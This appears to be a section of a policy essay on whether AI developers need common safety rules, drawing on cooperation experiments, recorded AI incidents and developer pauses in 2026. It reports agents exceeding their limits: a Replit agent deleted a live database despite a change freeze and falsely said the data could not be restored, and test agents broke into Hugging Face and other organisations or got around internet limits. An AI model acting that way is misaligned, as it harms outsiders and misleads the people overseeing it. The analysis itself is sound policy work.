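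The same reasoning applies to dangerous capabilities in AI. If developers knew which capability made disaster possible, each would have a strong reason to stop short of it, provided the others did too. Since they don't know, each extra month of caution reduces the risk only slightly, and most of the benefit goes to others. A law could set a common threshold for developers to stop at, but if it were set too high, they could all comply and still cause a disaster.

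### Fines, promises and free riders

The collective-risk game mixes free riding with the difficulty of guessing what others will do. Fehr and Gächter (1999) isolated free riding in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*. They gave each member of a four-person group 20 tokens per round. Each token put into a common project paid 0.4 tokens to every member, including the contributor. Contributors therefore got back 40 percent of what they put in, the same proportion as in the earlier example of five developers. If all four players gave everything, each would finish with 32 tokens instead of 20. But a player who kept everything while the other three gave everything would finish with 44.

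Each group played for ten rounds. By the last round, 53 to 75 percent of the players were giving nothing, and the rest gave little.

In another version, players saw what each member had given and could then pay to fine one another. Each penalty point took away 10 percent of the target's earnings for the round, and the first point against any player cost one token. Even small fines could make it unprofitable not to contribute. If each of the three contributors spent one token on fining the player with 44, that player would lose 13.2 tokens and end up with 30.8, less than the 32 they would have earned by cooperating.

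Players paid to fine others, which selfish players would never do, even in sessions where the groups changed every round and the person who imposed the fine was unlikely to benefit later. They fined the worst free riders most heavily. Average contributions stayed between 50 and 95 percent of what players had. In groups that stayed together, 82.5 percent of players gave everything in the final round.

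Cooperation can decay without fines even among people who are not especially selfish. Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, trace the decline to people who are willing to contribute if others do, but slightly less than the others. If everyone gives 80 percent of the last round's average, a group whose members start by giving 10 tokens each will be giving about 3 each after five more rounds. Testing could decline in the same way among developers that each do slightly less than their rivals, even if none of them decides to be careless.

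Talking is another way to sustain cooperation in a group. Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, had players share a resource that they could overuse, as fishers share a fishing ground. Some groups could talk, once or repeatedly, some could repeatedly penalise one another, and some talked once and could then use penalties. Ostrom and her colleagues concluded that people can make credible commitments without an outside authority to enforce them, as she had also argued from studies of fisheries and irrigation systems.

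Later work suggests that talking may matter more than penalties. In *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance*, letting players penalize each other did not increase cooperation, whether or not they could talk, while non-binding agreements worked well. The results may differ from Fehr and Gächter's because of the payoffs. Their project gave the same return on every token, whereas the later study used a resource whose return changed with use, which its authors considered more realistic. In *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, players in a game of shared risk did better when they could tell each other how they felt and what they expected. This helped cooperative players keep contributing when the group had fallen behind, but it didn't change the behavior of genuine free riders.

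This evidence gives mixed support for regulation. It supports the claim that cooperation tends to break down when free riders go unpunished. But where cooperation lasted, the players sustained it themselves, without a government. Whether AI companies could do the same depends on the tools they have. Fehr and Gächter's players knew exactly what each member had contributed and could fine a free rider while still contributing themselves. An AI developer can't see most of a rival's safety work and can't fine the rival, so its main threat is to start racing too, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

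Irwin's *Implications for climate-change policy of research on cooperation in social dilemmas*, a background paper for the World Bank, recommends that governments let cooperators punish defectors without having to stop cooperating themselves, and that they improve public information about who is cooperating. For AI companies, a regulator with inspectors and fines could provide both, as could an industry body with real powers if the companies agreed to set one up.

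### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had large language models play the race from Fernández Domingos and Han. They compared 60 playing records from each of seven models with records from 340 of the human participants. In the first five rounds, people played Unsafe 56 percent of the time. The rate was 17 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 22 percent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, 33 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, 54 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano, and between 73 and 83 percent for three Google Gemini models.

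People and models could play very differently even when their averages were similar. Human players covered almost the whole range from cautious to reckless, while most models stayed within a narrow band. Claude Opus 5 responded to risk much more sharply than people did, playing Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10 percent and almost never when it was 90 percent.

Pham and colleagues also ran 180 races with three, four or five players, using two of the models. GPT-5-nano played Unsafe 16 percent of the time with three players, 27 percent with four and 22 percent with five. GPT-5.4-nano did so 84, 87 and 84 percent of the time. The mathematical models predict that risk rises steadily as more firms join, and neither language model showed that pattern. But this is a poor test of the prediction, because adding players also changed the payoffs and the length of the instructions,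 and there were only ten races for each combination of model, risk level and group size.

A one-sentence description of the company's executive in the instructions affected the models' play more than the number of rivals did. Across the models that Pham and colleagues tested in this way, changing the description from the most cautious to the most daring raised Unsafe play by between 50 and 98 percentage points. Among the human participants, measured appetite for risk had made almost no difference.

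It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. The researchers tested an older and smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22 percent of the time. The study doesn't establish whether Claude Opus 5 was confused. These results could matter to someone who plans to let AI agents make competitive decisions, but they provide very little evidence about the people who run AI companies.

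### From volunteers to boards and governments

Prolific users are also quite unlike company directors. Participants in the race could earn at most £5 on top of a fixed £2 for about 20 minutes' work. They were anonymous, could not talk to their rival and would probably never meet them again. The heads of the leading AI companies know one another, watch each other's releases and can speak in public. If talking and reputation help volunteers cooperate, they may help executives too, and experiments that leave them out could make restraint look harder than it is.

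Other differences point the opposite way. A volunteer who plays Safe and loses gives up £2 of prize money and answers to nobody, whereas a board that holds back a product risks the money of shareholders who can replace it. People who run AI companies also chose to enter the race, so they may be more confident or competitive than a random volunteer. Governments answer to voters. *Extortionate strategies dominate the climate change game* (Milinski, 2015) came slightly closer to that situation by dividing 18 players into six "countries" of three. As the title indicates, extortionate strategies, which aim to take a larger share of the gains from other people's cooperation, did best.

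So we can't use a figure such as 56 percent to estimate how often a real developer will skip a safety test. The experiments are more useful as evidence against sweeping claims about human nature. The groups that fined their own free riders and went on contributing count against the claim that people never restrain themselves unless a state compels them. Other groups stopped just short of €120, which suggests that a shared danger is not always enough to make people careful.

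The experiments also leave out the public. In all of them, only the players making the choices could lose money, so the experiments test at most whether developers will protect one another. An experimenter could add outsiders at little expense, for instance by having each setback also take money from ten bystanders who had no say in the players' choices.

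## What recorded AI incidents show about who bears the harm

Real incidents also involve outsiders, whom the experiments left out. We can compare incidents by who was hurt, whether they had any dealings with the developer, how and when somebody traced the cause, who paid, and what changed afterwards. The answers are very different for an airline passenger who lost a refund and a company that unknowingly became part of someone else's safety test.

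### A refund and a deleted database

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could claim the discount within 90 days of buying the ticket. The airline's policy did not allow claims after the trip. Moffatt bought two flights at full price, applied for the discount and did not get it. The following February, after Moffatt sent a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, an airline representative admitted that it contained "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot.

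In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada told British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, that it was not liable for what its chatbot told people. The tribunal disagreed because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. It ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and a C$125 fee, for a total of C$812.02. Moffatt had no lawyer and didn't need one, since there was only one possible defendant and a screenshot proved what the chatbot had said.

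But the claim depended on Moffatt being a customer. The tribunal found that the airline owed a duty of care because of their commercial relationship, so a stranger would have needed some other basis for a claim. The airline paid because it was the business using the chatbot. If an outside supplier built it, the mistake would have affected that supplier only through the airline's complaints or lost orders, much like the supplier in Tsoy's model.

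The second local case involved a business customer, Jason Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a software business community. In July 2025 he was trying out an AI coding agent made by Replit. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, even though Lemkin had ordered a freeze on all changes. The agent then told him that he could not restore the data, but he was able to restore it himself.

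The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page dates the deletion to July 18. By July 20, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, had publicly called it unacceptable. The company began automatically separating customers' test databases from their live ones, and promised better recovery tools and a mode in which the agent could plan without making changes. Masad also promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation, according to NDTV.

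Replit behaved as the theory of local accidents predicts, and began fixing the fault within days of its customer Lemkin complaining publicly. Lemkin had an audience, and a less prominent customer might have waited longer. The executives whose records were in the database were less able to protect themselves than he was, because they may never have heard of Replit and could not have backed up his records.

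### Break-ins during tests

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks. The models were running as agents, which can take long series of actions on a computer without a person directing each step. While looking for answers to the test, some of them broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained a limited amount of private data and took credentials for the company's messaging system. They also copied some private test data into a public dataset.

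Hugging Face had no part in the test. It detected the intrusion, closed the security holes, rebuilt the affected machines, brought in outside specialists and reported the attack to law enforcement without knowing whose agents were responsible. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, it said it had found no sign of tampering with public models. It still advised its users to replace their access tokens, which created work for people even further removed from OpenAI.

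OpenAI's monitoring flagged suspicious activity on July 19, and the company connected it to Hugging Face on July 20, nine days after the agents first got into Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI disclosed the connection publicly on July 21, five days after Hugging Face's own announcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed several earlier signs of trouble. According to OpenAI, one team noticed in late May that agents were reaching the internet without permission, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand how serious it was.

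Both companies spent money on the aftermath. Forlini (2026) reported in *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* that OpenAI's investigation used 3 million hours of computing on AI chips, which experts valued at $4 million to $15 million. Some of that may have come out of the existing research budget. The money paid for the investigation and did not compensate anyone.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, chose not to sue OpenAI. *Hugging Face потребовала от OpenAI $100 млн после инцидента с ИИ-атакой* (2026), a report by the Russian site iXBT on his CNN interview, says that his company of about 200 people had neither the resources nor the wish for long litigation against the largest AI developers. Instead, he asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power. TechSpot describes this as access for developers and researchers working on new security tools. Asked whether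 OpenAI had responded, he said only that the talks were good.

This looks a little like Coase's two neighbours settling a dispute privately, except that much of the benefit would go to the public. It is less encouraging for anyone who hopes courts will make developers pay, because the case never reached a judge even though the victim was a well-known company, the developer had admitted responsibility and there were detailed logs. OpenAI itself called the break-in a "warning shot", but Weil's plan to charge developers for near misses depends on someone bringing a claim.

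Forlini reported that OpenAI had found four services besides Hugging Face that its agents had breached. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters there could be more.

### Victims who had not noticed

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review the records of 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six runs, its Claude models entered the real systems of three outside organisations. A company called Irregular provided the test environment, which should have been sealed but was connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Irregular and Anthropic.

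In the case Anthropic considered the most serious of the three, a model took credentials at one organisation and reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data. Another model published a harmful software package in a public library. The package stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials stolen from it to get further into the company's systems. In the third case, a model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

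The figure of three organisations excludes any other owners of the remaining 14 systems that ran the package, as well as the people whose information may have been in the database.

The earliest incident dates from April. Anthropic began its review on July 23, had found all three cases by the next day and notified the organisations on July 27, though by July 30 it was still trying to reach one of them. Unlike Hugging Face, which knew that it had an intruder, the two organisations Anthropic reached had noticed nothing, so they could not have complained, sued or changed their passwords. Even the most generous liability rule cannot help victims who are unaware of an incident until someone else tells them about it.

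Anthropic said it was working with the two organisations to repair the damage. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) set out new practices for outside groups that test Anthropic's models with reduced safeguards. These groups should seal the test environment by default, check it before every evaluation, tell the model exactly which systems it may access, and monitor it. Both companies also paused some of their testing or training.

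The same document mentions another incident that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported on August 4. Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet while the institute was testing it. A rule that covered only developers would therefore miss some organisations whose tests can harm outsiders.

### Images with no known author

Bengio and colleagues use the example of sexual images made without the subject's consent. These often leave much less evidence than a break-in. The person in the picture may never have used an AI product. The person who made it may be anonymous and may have run the model on a private computer that sends no records to any company. The victim may hear about the image from a friend months later, or never. Even if she finds it, she may not be able to tell which model produced it, and deleting one copy does not remove the others.

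A single case of this kind is local, but many together are closer to a society-wide harm. To use invented figures, suppose such images do $5,000 worth of harm to each of 100,000 people, and finding and suing the person responsible would cost each victim $20,000. Nobody would sue, so $500 million of harm would lead to no damages. Moffatt's claim was worth bringing because it cost C$125 and the defendant was obvious.

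However, these images are weak evidence for rules on frontier AI in particular. Making a convincing fake photograph does not require the most capable general-purpose model, and a rule that bound only frontier developers would not reach people using older models already on thousands of computers. To address that use, a government would have to act against the people who make the images or the websites that host them.

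| Case | Who got hurt? | Any dealings with the developer? | Who traced the cause, and when? | Who paid? | What changed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air Canada chatbot | One passenger | Customer of the airline that used it | The passenger, within three months | The airline, by order of a tribunal | The airline noted the error so it could update the chatbot |
| Replit database | SaaStr, with a risk to those in its records | Yes, as a customer | The customer, within days | Replit promised a refund, and the customer restored the data | Separate test and live databases |
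| Hugging Face break-in | Hugging Face and at least four other services | None connected with the test | OpenAI, after nine days | Both companies spent money, with no announced settlement by early August | Tighter isolation and more monitoring at OpenAI |
| Break-ins by Anthropic's models | Three organisations and possibly others | None connected with the tests | Anthropic, about three months after the earliest case | Anthropic worked on repairs with two of them | New practices for outside testers |
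| Non-consensual sexual images | The people depicted | Often none | Often nobody | Mostly the victims | No single developer has to respond |

### What a rule on release would miss

The 2026 break-ins support the first premise of the argument for common rules and show that a model can harm outsiders before it is released. OpenAI never intended to release the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, so a law requiring safety approval before release would not have applied to it.

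Requiring more tests would not have helped either, because the tests caused the harm. Both companies had removed some of the usual safeguards to find out what their models could do. That is a sensible way to measure a dangerous ability only in an environment that isolates the model from everyone else. A law that required more such tests without specifying how to contain them could lead to more break-ins.

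It is less clear whether these cases support the rest of the argument, which blames weak incentives. Some of the missing precautions were cheap. Anthropic thought its models would probably have stayed off the internet if their instructions had clearly specified which systems were within bounds. Delangue, speaking to Forlini about OpenAI, called constant monitoring of agents' logs "101", or basic. Even a purely selfish developer has good reason to take precautions like these. If a precaution costs $100,000 and a break-in costs the developer at least $4 million to investigate, the precaution pays for itself by removing a 1 in 40 chance of a break-in, even without counting the harm to victims or the bad publicity. So mistakes by the companies are probably at least part of the explanation.

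Some evidence suggests that haste played a part. Anthropic wrote in its August account that by spring 2026 it was producing training environments faster than its systems could vet them, and that it suspected the flawed ones that got through had contributed to the incidents. This pace is consistent with a race between companies, but ambitious staff or impatient customers could also explain it, and Anthropic did not attribute it to pressure from rivals in the account.

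The way the news spread supports voluntary action more than the theory might suggest. Although no law required it to, Anthropic started its review two days after OpenAI's announcement, then published its findings and encouraged other developers to search their own records. But Hugging Face, the victim, was the first organisation to go public, and OpenAI admitted its part only after that.

### Large local accidents

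The break-ins were limited in ways that the catastrophe in the collective action argument would not be. Investigators traced each one to a particular company, which admitted it. The victims could close the holes and replace their passwords. Nobody has linked a death to the break-ins. They therefore resemble large local accidents, with the important difference that the victims were strangers to the companies.

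In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 specialists in late 2025 to rate 24 kinds of AI risk. On their scale, a financial loss of $1 million to $100 million was "substantial", and a catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The estimated cost of OpenAI's investigation falls in the "substantial" range. Even at $15 million, it would have to be more than 6,000 times larger to count as a catastrophe. The estimate leaves out the victims' own costs, but these are unlikely to close the gap.

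The break-ins do show that a developer can lose track of what its models are doing for days or months. Security experts told Forlini that similar events would probably continue, and that in a worse case the target could be a bank or a hospital. An intruder in a hospital's network could kill patients even if the developer noticed within nine days. But a hospital break-in would still cause far fewer than a million deaths, and the recorded cases provide little evidence of how likely harm is to escalate to that scale.

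### The harm that gets written down

Records of AI incidents are more likely to include local accidents than society-wide harms. The AI Incident Database can list the Replit deletion because it has a date, a company and a victim. The OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026) classes that break-in as an incident because it directly harmed property and an organisation's assets. A gradual loss of trust in the news is harder to record because it has no date and no victim who can report it.

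A harm enters the record only if somebody notices it, realises that AI was involved and reports it. Several small obstacles to these steps can easily combine to produce a large bias. To use invented figures, suppose each step has a 90 percent chance of happening for a local accident, while the chances for a spread-out harm are 50, 20 and 10 percent. If there were 100 cases of each, the record would contain about 73 local accidents and one spread-out harm, and a reader who trusted it would conclude that almost all harm from AI is local.

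The two organisations that Anthropic reached had failed at the first step. The break-ins are on record only because Hugging Face went public, OpenAI then identified its own agents, and Anthropic decided to check. Nobody knows how many similar cases remain in the records of developers that have not looked, or have looked and said nothing. It is also unfair to rank companies by their number of known incidents, because a company that never searches its records will appear to have done no harm.

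Some biases work the other way. Journalists are much more likely to write about a swarm of AI agents breaking into a company than about a chatbot that gives thousands of people slightly wrong tax advice. A missing record is also not evidence that a hidden harm is large, because if every gap in the data counted as proof of unreported damage, no data could refute the claim.

The record is least informative about very rare disasters. If the chance of an AI catastrophe were 5 percent a year, the chance of three years without one would be 86 percent, compared with 97 percent if the yearly chance were 1 percent. Three years without a catastrophe therefore hardly help to decide between those two estimates, but they count heavily against an estimate of 50 percent a year, which would give them only about a 12 percent chance.

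Expert surveys can cover harms that have not happened yet, but they measure opinion. The specialists Saeri and colleagues surveyed gave 18 of the 24 risks more than a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if nobody took extra precautions. They judged AI users and the general public to be the most vulnerable, and developers and governing bodies to be the most responsible for dealing with the risks. Saeri and colleagues conclude that this mismatch misaligns incentives. Their conclusion is close to the collective action argument, except that AI users are also the developers' customers.

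For harms that are already common, such as sexual images made without consent, a random survey of the public would be more useful than a list of incidents. It would reach people who never reported what happened to them, but it would still miss those who do not know the images exist.

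## How developers have behaved when restraint was costly

If the collective action argument is right, a developer will seldom hold back alone when doing so requires a large sacrifice. It may still take precautions that require little sacrifice, or pause to protect itself. One company's pause therefore counts against the argument only if the company gave up a lot and had little self-interested reason to pause. Its rivals' response also matters, because models of racing firms differ on whether one firm's restraint leads the others to slow down.

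Anthropic dropped a promise to pause in February 2026, but both it and OpenAI held back several times between that summer and November.

### The promise Anthropic dropped

Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. It dropped that promise in version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026.

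In the new version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic blamed "a collective action problem". It argued that the total risk depends on what several developers do. If one paused to add safeguards while others continued without them, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for.

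Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor also reported that Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, and Google DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, had recently suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators.

Anthropic still promises to delay its most capable models in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, it will delay them until it can argue strongly that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor at the frontier can make such an argument, it will delay them until its own safeguards are as good as theirs. When a single competitor finds a better safeguard at a reasonable cost, Anthropic promises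 only to make a significant effort to match it.

In Askell and colleagues' terms, a large lead means low exposure and careful rivals mean high trust. Anthropic's remaining promises apply when restraint would put it at little disadvantage or when its rivals also show restraint. They don't apply to a close race with at least one careless rival, which is the situation the collective action argument is about. The promise to match careful rivals is also easy to escape, because it applies only if every rival is careful enough. If Anthropic had four rivals, and each independently had an 80 percent chance of being careful enough, there would be only a 41 percent chance that all four were.

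None of this proves that competition was the real reason. A company that simply found its old promise inconvenient would probably give the same explanation. Anthropic also had a practical reason to loosen its rules. It could not yet specify which tests would show that a model had become dangerous, or which safeguards would then be enough.

People also disagree about how firm the old promise was. In a discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter conceded that an early description of such commitments did not explicitly promise a unilateral pause, but thought it would be odd to read a promise to delay "if needed" as no longer applying whenever other developers carried on. Either way, Anthropic could change the wording with its board's approval, after consulting a trust that helps oversee the company. By July 8 Anthropic had issued four more versions of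 the policy, though some of the changes may have been minor.

### Five decisions to hold back

OpenAI paused training twice. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, it stopped some reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026) that this pause lasted two weeks. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026), the company also kept its largest planned run on hold until August 28.

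On September 20 an agent in another training run got around the limits on its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI then said it would pause training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026). The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident in its additional safeguards.

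OpenAI also shelved the release of a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* dates the decision to September 28 and attributes it to safety concerns that the company's own researchers raised.

Anthropic first paused in the summer, when it stopped using its higher-risk training environments for several weeks after its models had broken into other organisations. On November 30, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next model from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that no safety or security incident caused the delay. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as people intend. The company had also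 paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

| Step | What prompted it | How long | Other reasons to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses some training (August) | The Hugging Face break-in | Two weeks, and longer for the largest run | Bad publicity and possible lawsuits |
| Anthropic pauses higher-risk training environments (summer) | Break-ins by its own models | Several weeks | Bad publicity and possible lawsuits |
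| OpenAI pauses training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models (September) | An agent that got around internet limits | Until OpenAI trusts its new safeguards | Another break-in could bring lawsuits or new laws |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | Concerns among its researchers | Planned October release shelved | Customers may not want a model that exceeds its instructions |
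| Anthropic delays its next model (November) | No incident, by its own account | At least six weeks | Valuable weights to protect, and critics to answer |

The first four steps followed an incident or a worrying test result. They resemble Replit's response to the deleted database, except that the victims of the break-ins were outsiders. A company whose agents have broken into somebody else's servers has to think about lawsuits, nervous customers and possible new laws. It would also want to know what went wrong before its agents did the same to a bank. These pauses show that developers sometimes stop when a danger becomes obvious, but not that they will stop for the sake of outsiders.

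The November delay is a better counterexample because, on Amodei's account, nothing had gone wrong. But Anthropic was under other pressure. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company in recent months. A coalition had declared it an unsafe laboratory, and more than 100 protesters had gathered outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading. A company that recruits people by promising to be careful has commercial reasons to answer such criticism.

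It is hard to find a case in which one developer's pause led another to pause. The summer pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic came close together, but each company had its own break-ins to deal with. Mark Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat, but Meta had also had its own incident in August.

Google appears to have kept releasing models while OpenAI held one back. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan and not very reliable source, counts four new frontier models from Google between mid-October and November 18. Those releases can't show how Google responded to Anthropic's delay, because Amodei didn't announce it until November 30. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, restraint spreads when a rival can see it and respond, so a company that announces a delay weeks after it starts gives its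 rivals less opportunity to join in.

### What the delays cost

A company that withholds a finished model loses sales, but its staff may still use the model to build the next one. Elon Musk, the head of xAI, said in September that he thought research was unlikely to slow but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Shelving a release reduces the danger from customers and criminals, though it may not slow the race. OpenAI's September pause went further because it also covered tool use by its most capable models.

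Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Gan's model offers one way to check this. If competition is as strong as Gan assumes, when a developer falls six weeks behind two rivals it was level with, its chance of winning the prize falls from 33 to about 31 percent. This reduces its expected winnings by roughly 7 percent. That is a lot of money for a company hoping to earn hundreds of billions of dollars, but it is a much smaller loss than the near-certain defeat Gan calculated for a lone developer that almost stops capability research.

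The delay also looks smaller beside the company's recent speed. METR estimated in a review that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report. Even if the delay had stopped all progress for six weeks, the other 46 weeks of the year, at double speed, would still produce as much as 92 weeks at the old pace.

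Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day the delay was announced. Scripps News put the company's value at around $1.3 trillion, so the rise was worth roughly $200 billion to shareholders. This is some evidence against the claim that financial markets punish caution.

One day's share price is weak evidence, however. Investors may have thought that the rules Amodei asked for would help an established company, or that the delay was a sign that the next model was unusually powerful. Nolan also reported unconfirmed rumours that weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption. But if shareholders do reward caution, the third premise of the argument for common rules is weaker than its supporters think, and Anthropic gave up less by delaying.

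Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that caution often benefits a developer. He calls this a "Race to the Top". When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few of these messages, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists can have a similar effect.

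Amodei's account answers the collective action argument for any precaution that attracts staff or customers, but he is describing his own company's influence and gives no figures. He admits that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the field. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic induces its rivals to race towards more powerful AI as well as better safety, which is a bad trade if even the best safety practices are inadequate.

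The waiting period that Anthropic adopted in November is a more direct measure of how much a developer's restraint depends on its rivals. For 14 days, the company will not use a newly trained model that advances the frontier to help build future models, except for safety work. Amodei fears that AI systems could otherwise start building their own successors too quickly for people to keep up. He wants Congress to require all developers to wait 60 to 90 days, so he would accept a delay four to six times as long if his rivals had to accept it too. Some of the difference may reflect a wish to test the idea first, since Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that he presented the company's voluntary measures as experiments. Even so, we would expect a gap of this kind if the collective action argument is right.

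### Promises made together

On September 12, Amodei had already asked the whole industry to deliberately slow the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work and institutions could keep up, which he called pacing (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). He had changed his mind because AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, which made progress much faster, and because the Hugging Face break-in had shown how a group of agents could pursue a goal nobody had set them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

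He had seen little point in a pause in 2023, because the models of the time were too simple for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. By 2026, he argued, an extra year or two of research on current models could greatly reduce the risk.

His plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators lasting access to its work, similar to an employee's.
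2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

The only measure Anthropic committed to on its own in September was the evaluators, who can check a company's work without slowing it much. Amodei left the limits on speed to collective action, and wrote that a coordinated strategy would buy time without sacrificing commercial advantage. A passage quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* calls regulation the most effective method because it also covers companies that are unwilling to cooperate. The Indian Express's *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei wanted the companies to set standards together in the meantime, because laws take time.

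Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators as well. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Musk and Hassabis also expressed support for the proposal. This is probably the clearest case in 2026 of one company's voluntary step leading a rival to match it. However, thezvi writes that the companies have since given evaluators less than an employee's full access, partly to protect their trade secrets. The promise spread quickly when it required little of the companies, but they scaled it back once it became harder to keep.

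President Trump rejected a slowdown. On September 29 he and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence instead. The signatories came from Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes most of the text, in which each company promises four layers of control:

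- internal controls that monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and keep them from hacking into other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and sees that the company fixes any problems
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the controls and receives the reports

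These promises address the summer's break-ins. The first covers training, so it applies to models that a rule on release would miss. But none of the four layers limits how fast a company may develop AI, and the companies did not agree on a common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. Each signatory can therefore choose its own auditor and help decide what counts as a pass.

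The Accord carries no penalty for companies that break it. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes it as legally unenforceable and quotes Trump calling it "morally binding". The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that he also called the approach corporate "self-policing". A company that lied about its controls might still face a claim for deceiving customers or investors, but someone would have to discover the lie and bring the claim.

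In the earlier example of five developers, each gained 6 by breaking a promise to take the precaution. The Accord would remove that incentive only if bad publicity, an auditor's report or a worried board set the company back by more than 6. Those pressures may be enough to secure cheap controls that most signatories wanted anyway, and regular meetings could help them learn whether to trust one another. The same pressures are unlikely to secure a delay that could lose a company its lead. The Accord also binds only those who signed. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the White House meeting but did not sign.

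### May rivals agree to slow down?

An industry agreement on speed would also face a legal problem. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids companies from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. The typical case is a cartel, whose members agree to produce less so they can charge more. Suppose five AI companies agreed not to train larger models before next summer. They might do it for safety, but their customers would have to wait for better models, and each company could keep selling its old one without fear that a rival would overtake it.

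Good intentions are a poor defence against an antitrust claim. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society had banned its members from bidding against one another on price, and argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety. It held that Congress had already decided in favour of competition, so courts should ask only how an agreement affects it. AI companies would be making much the same argument if they defended an agreement to slow down by saying that competition makes them careless.

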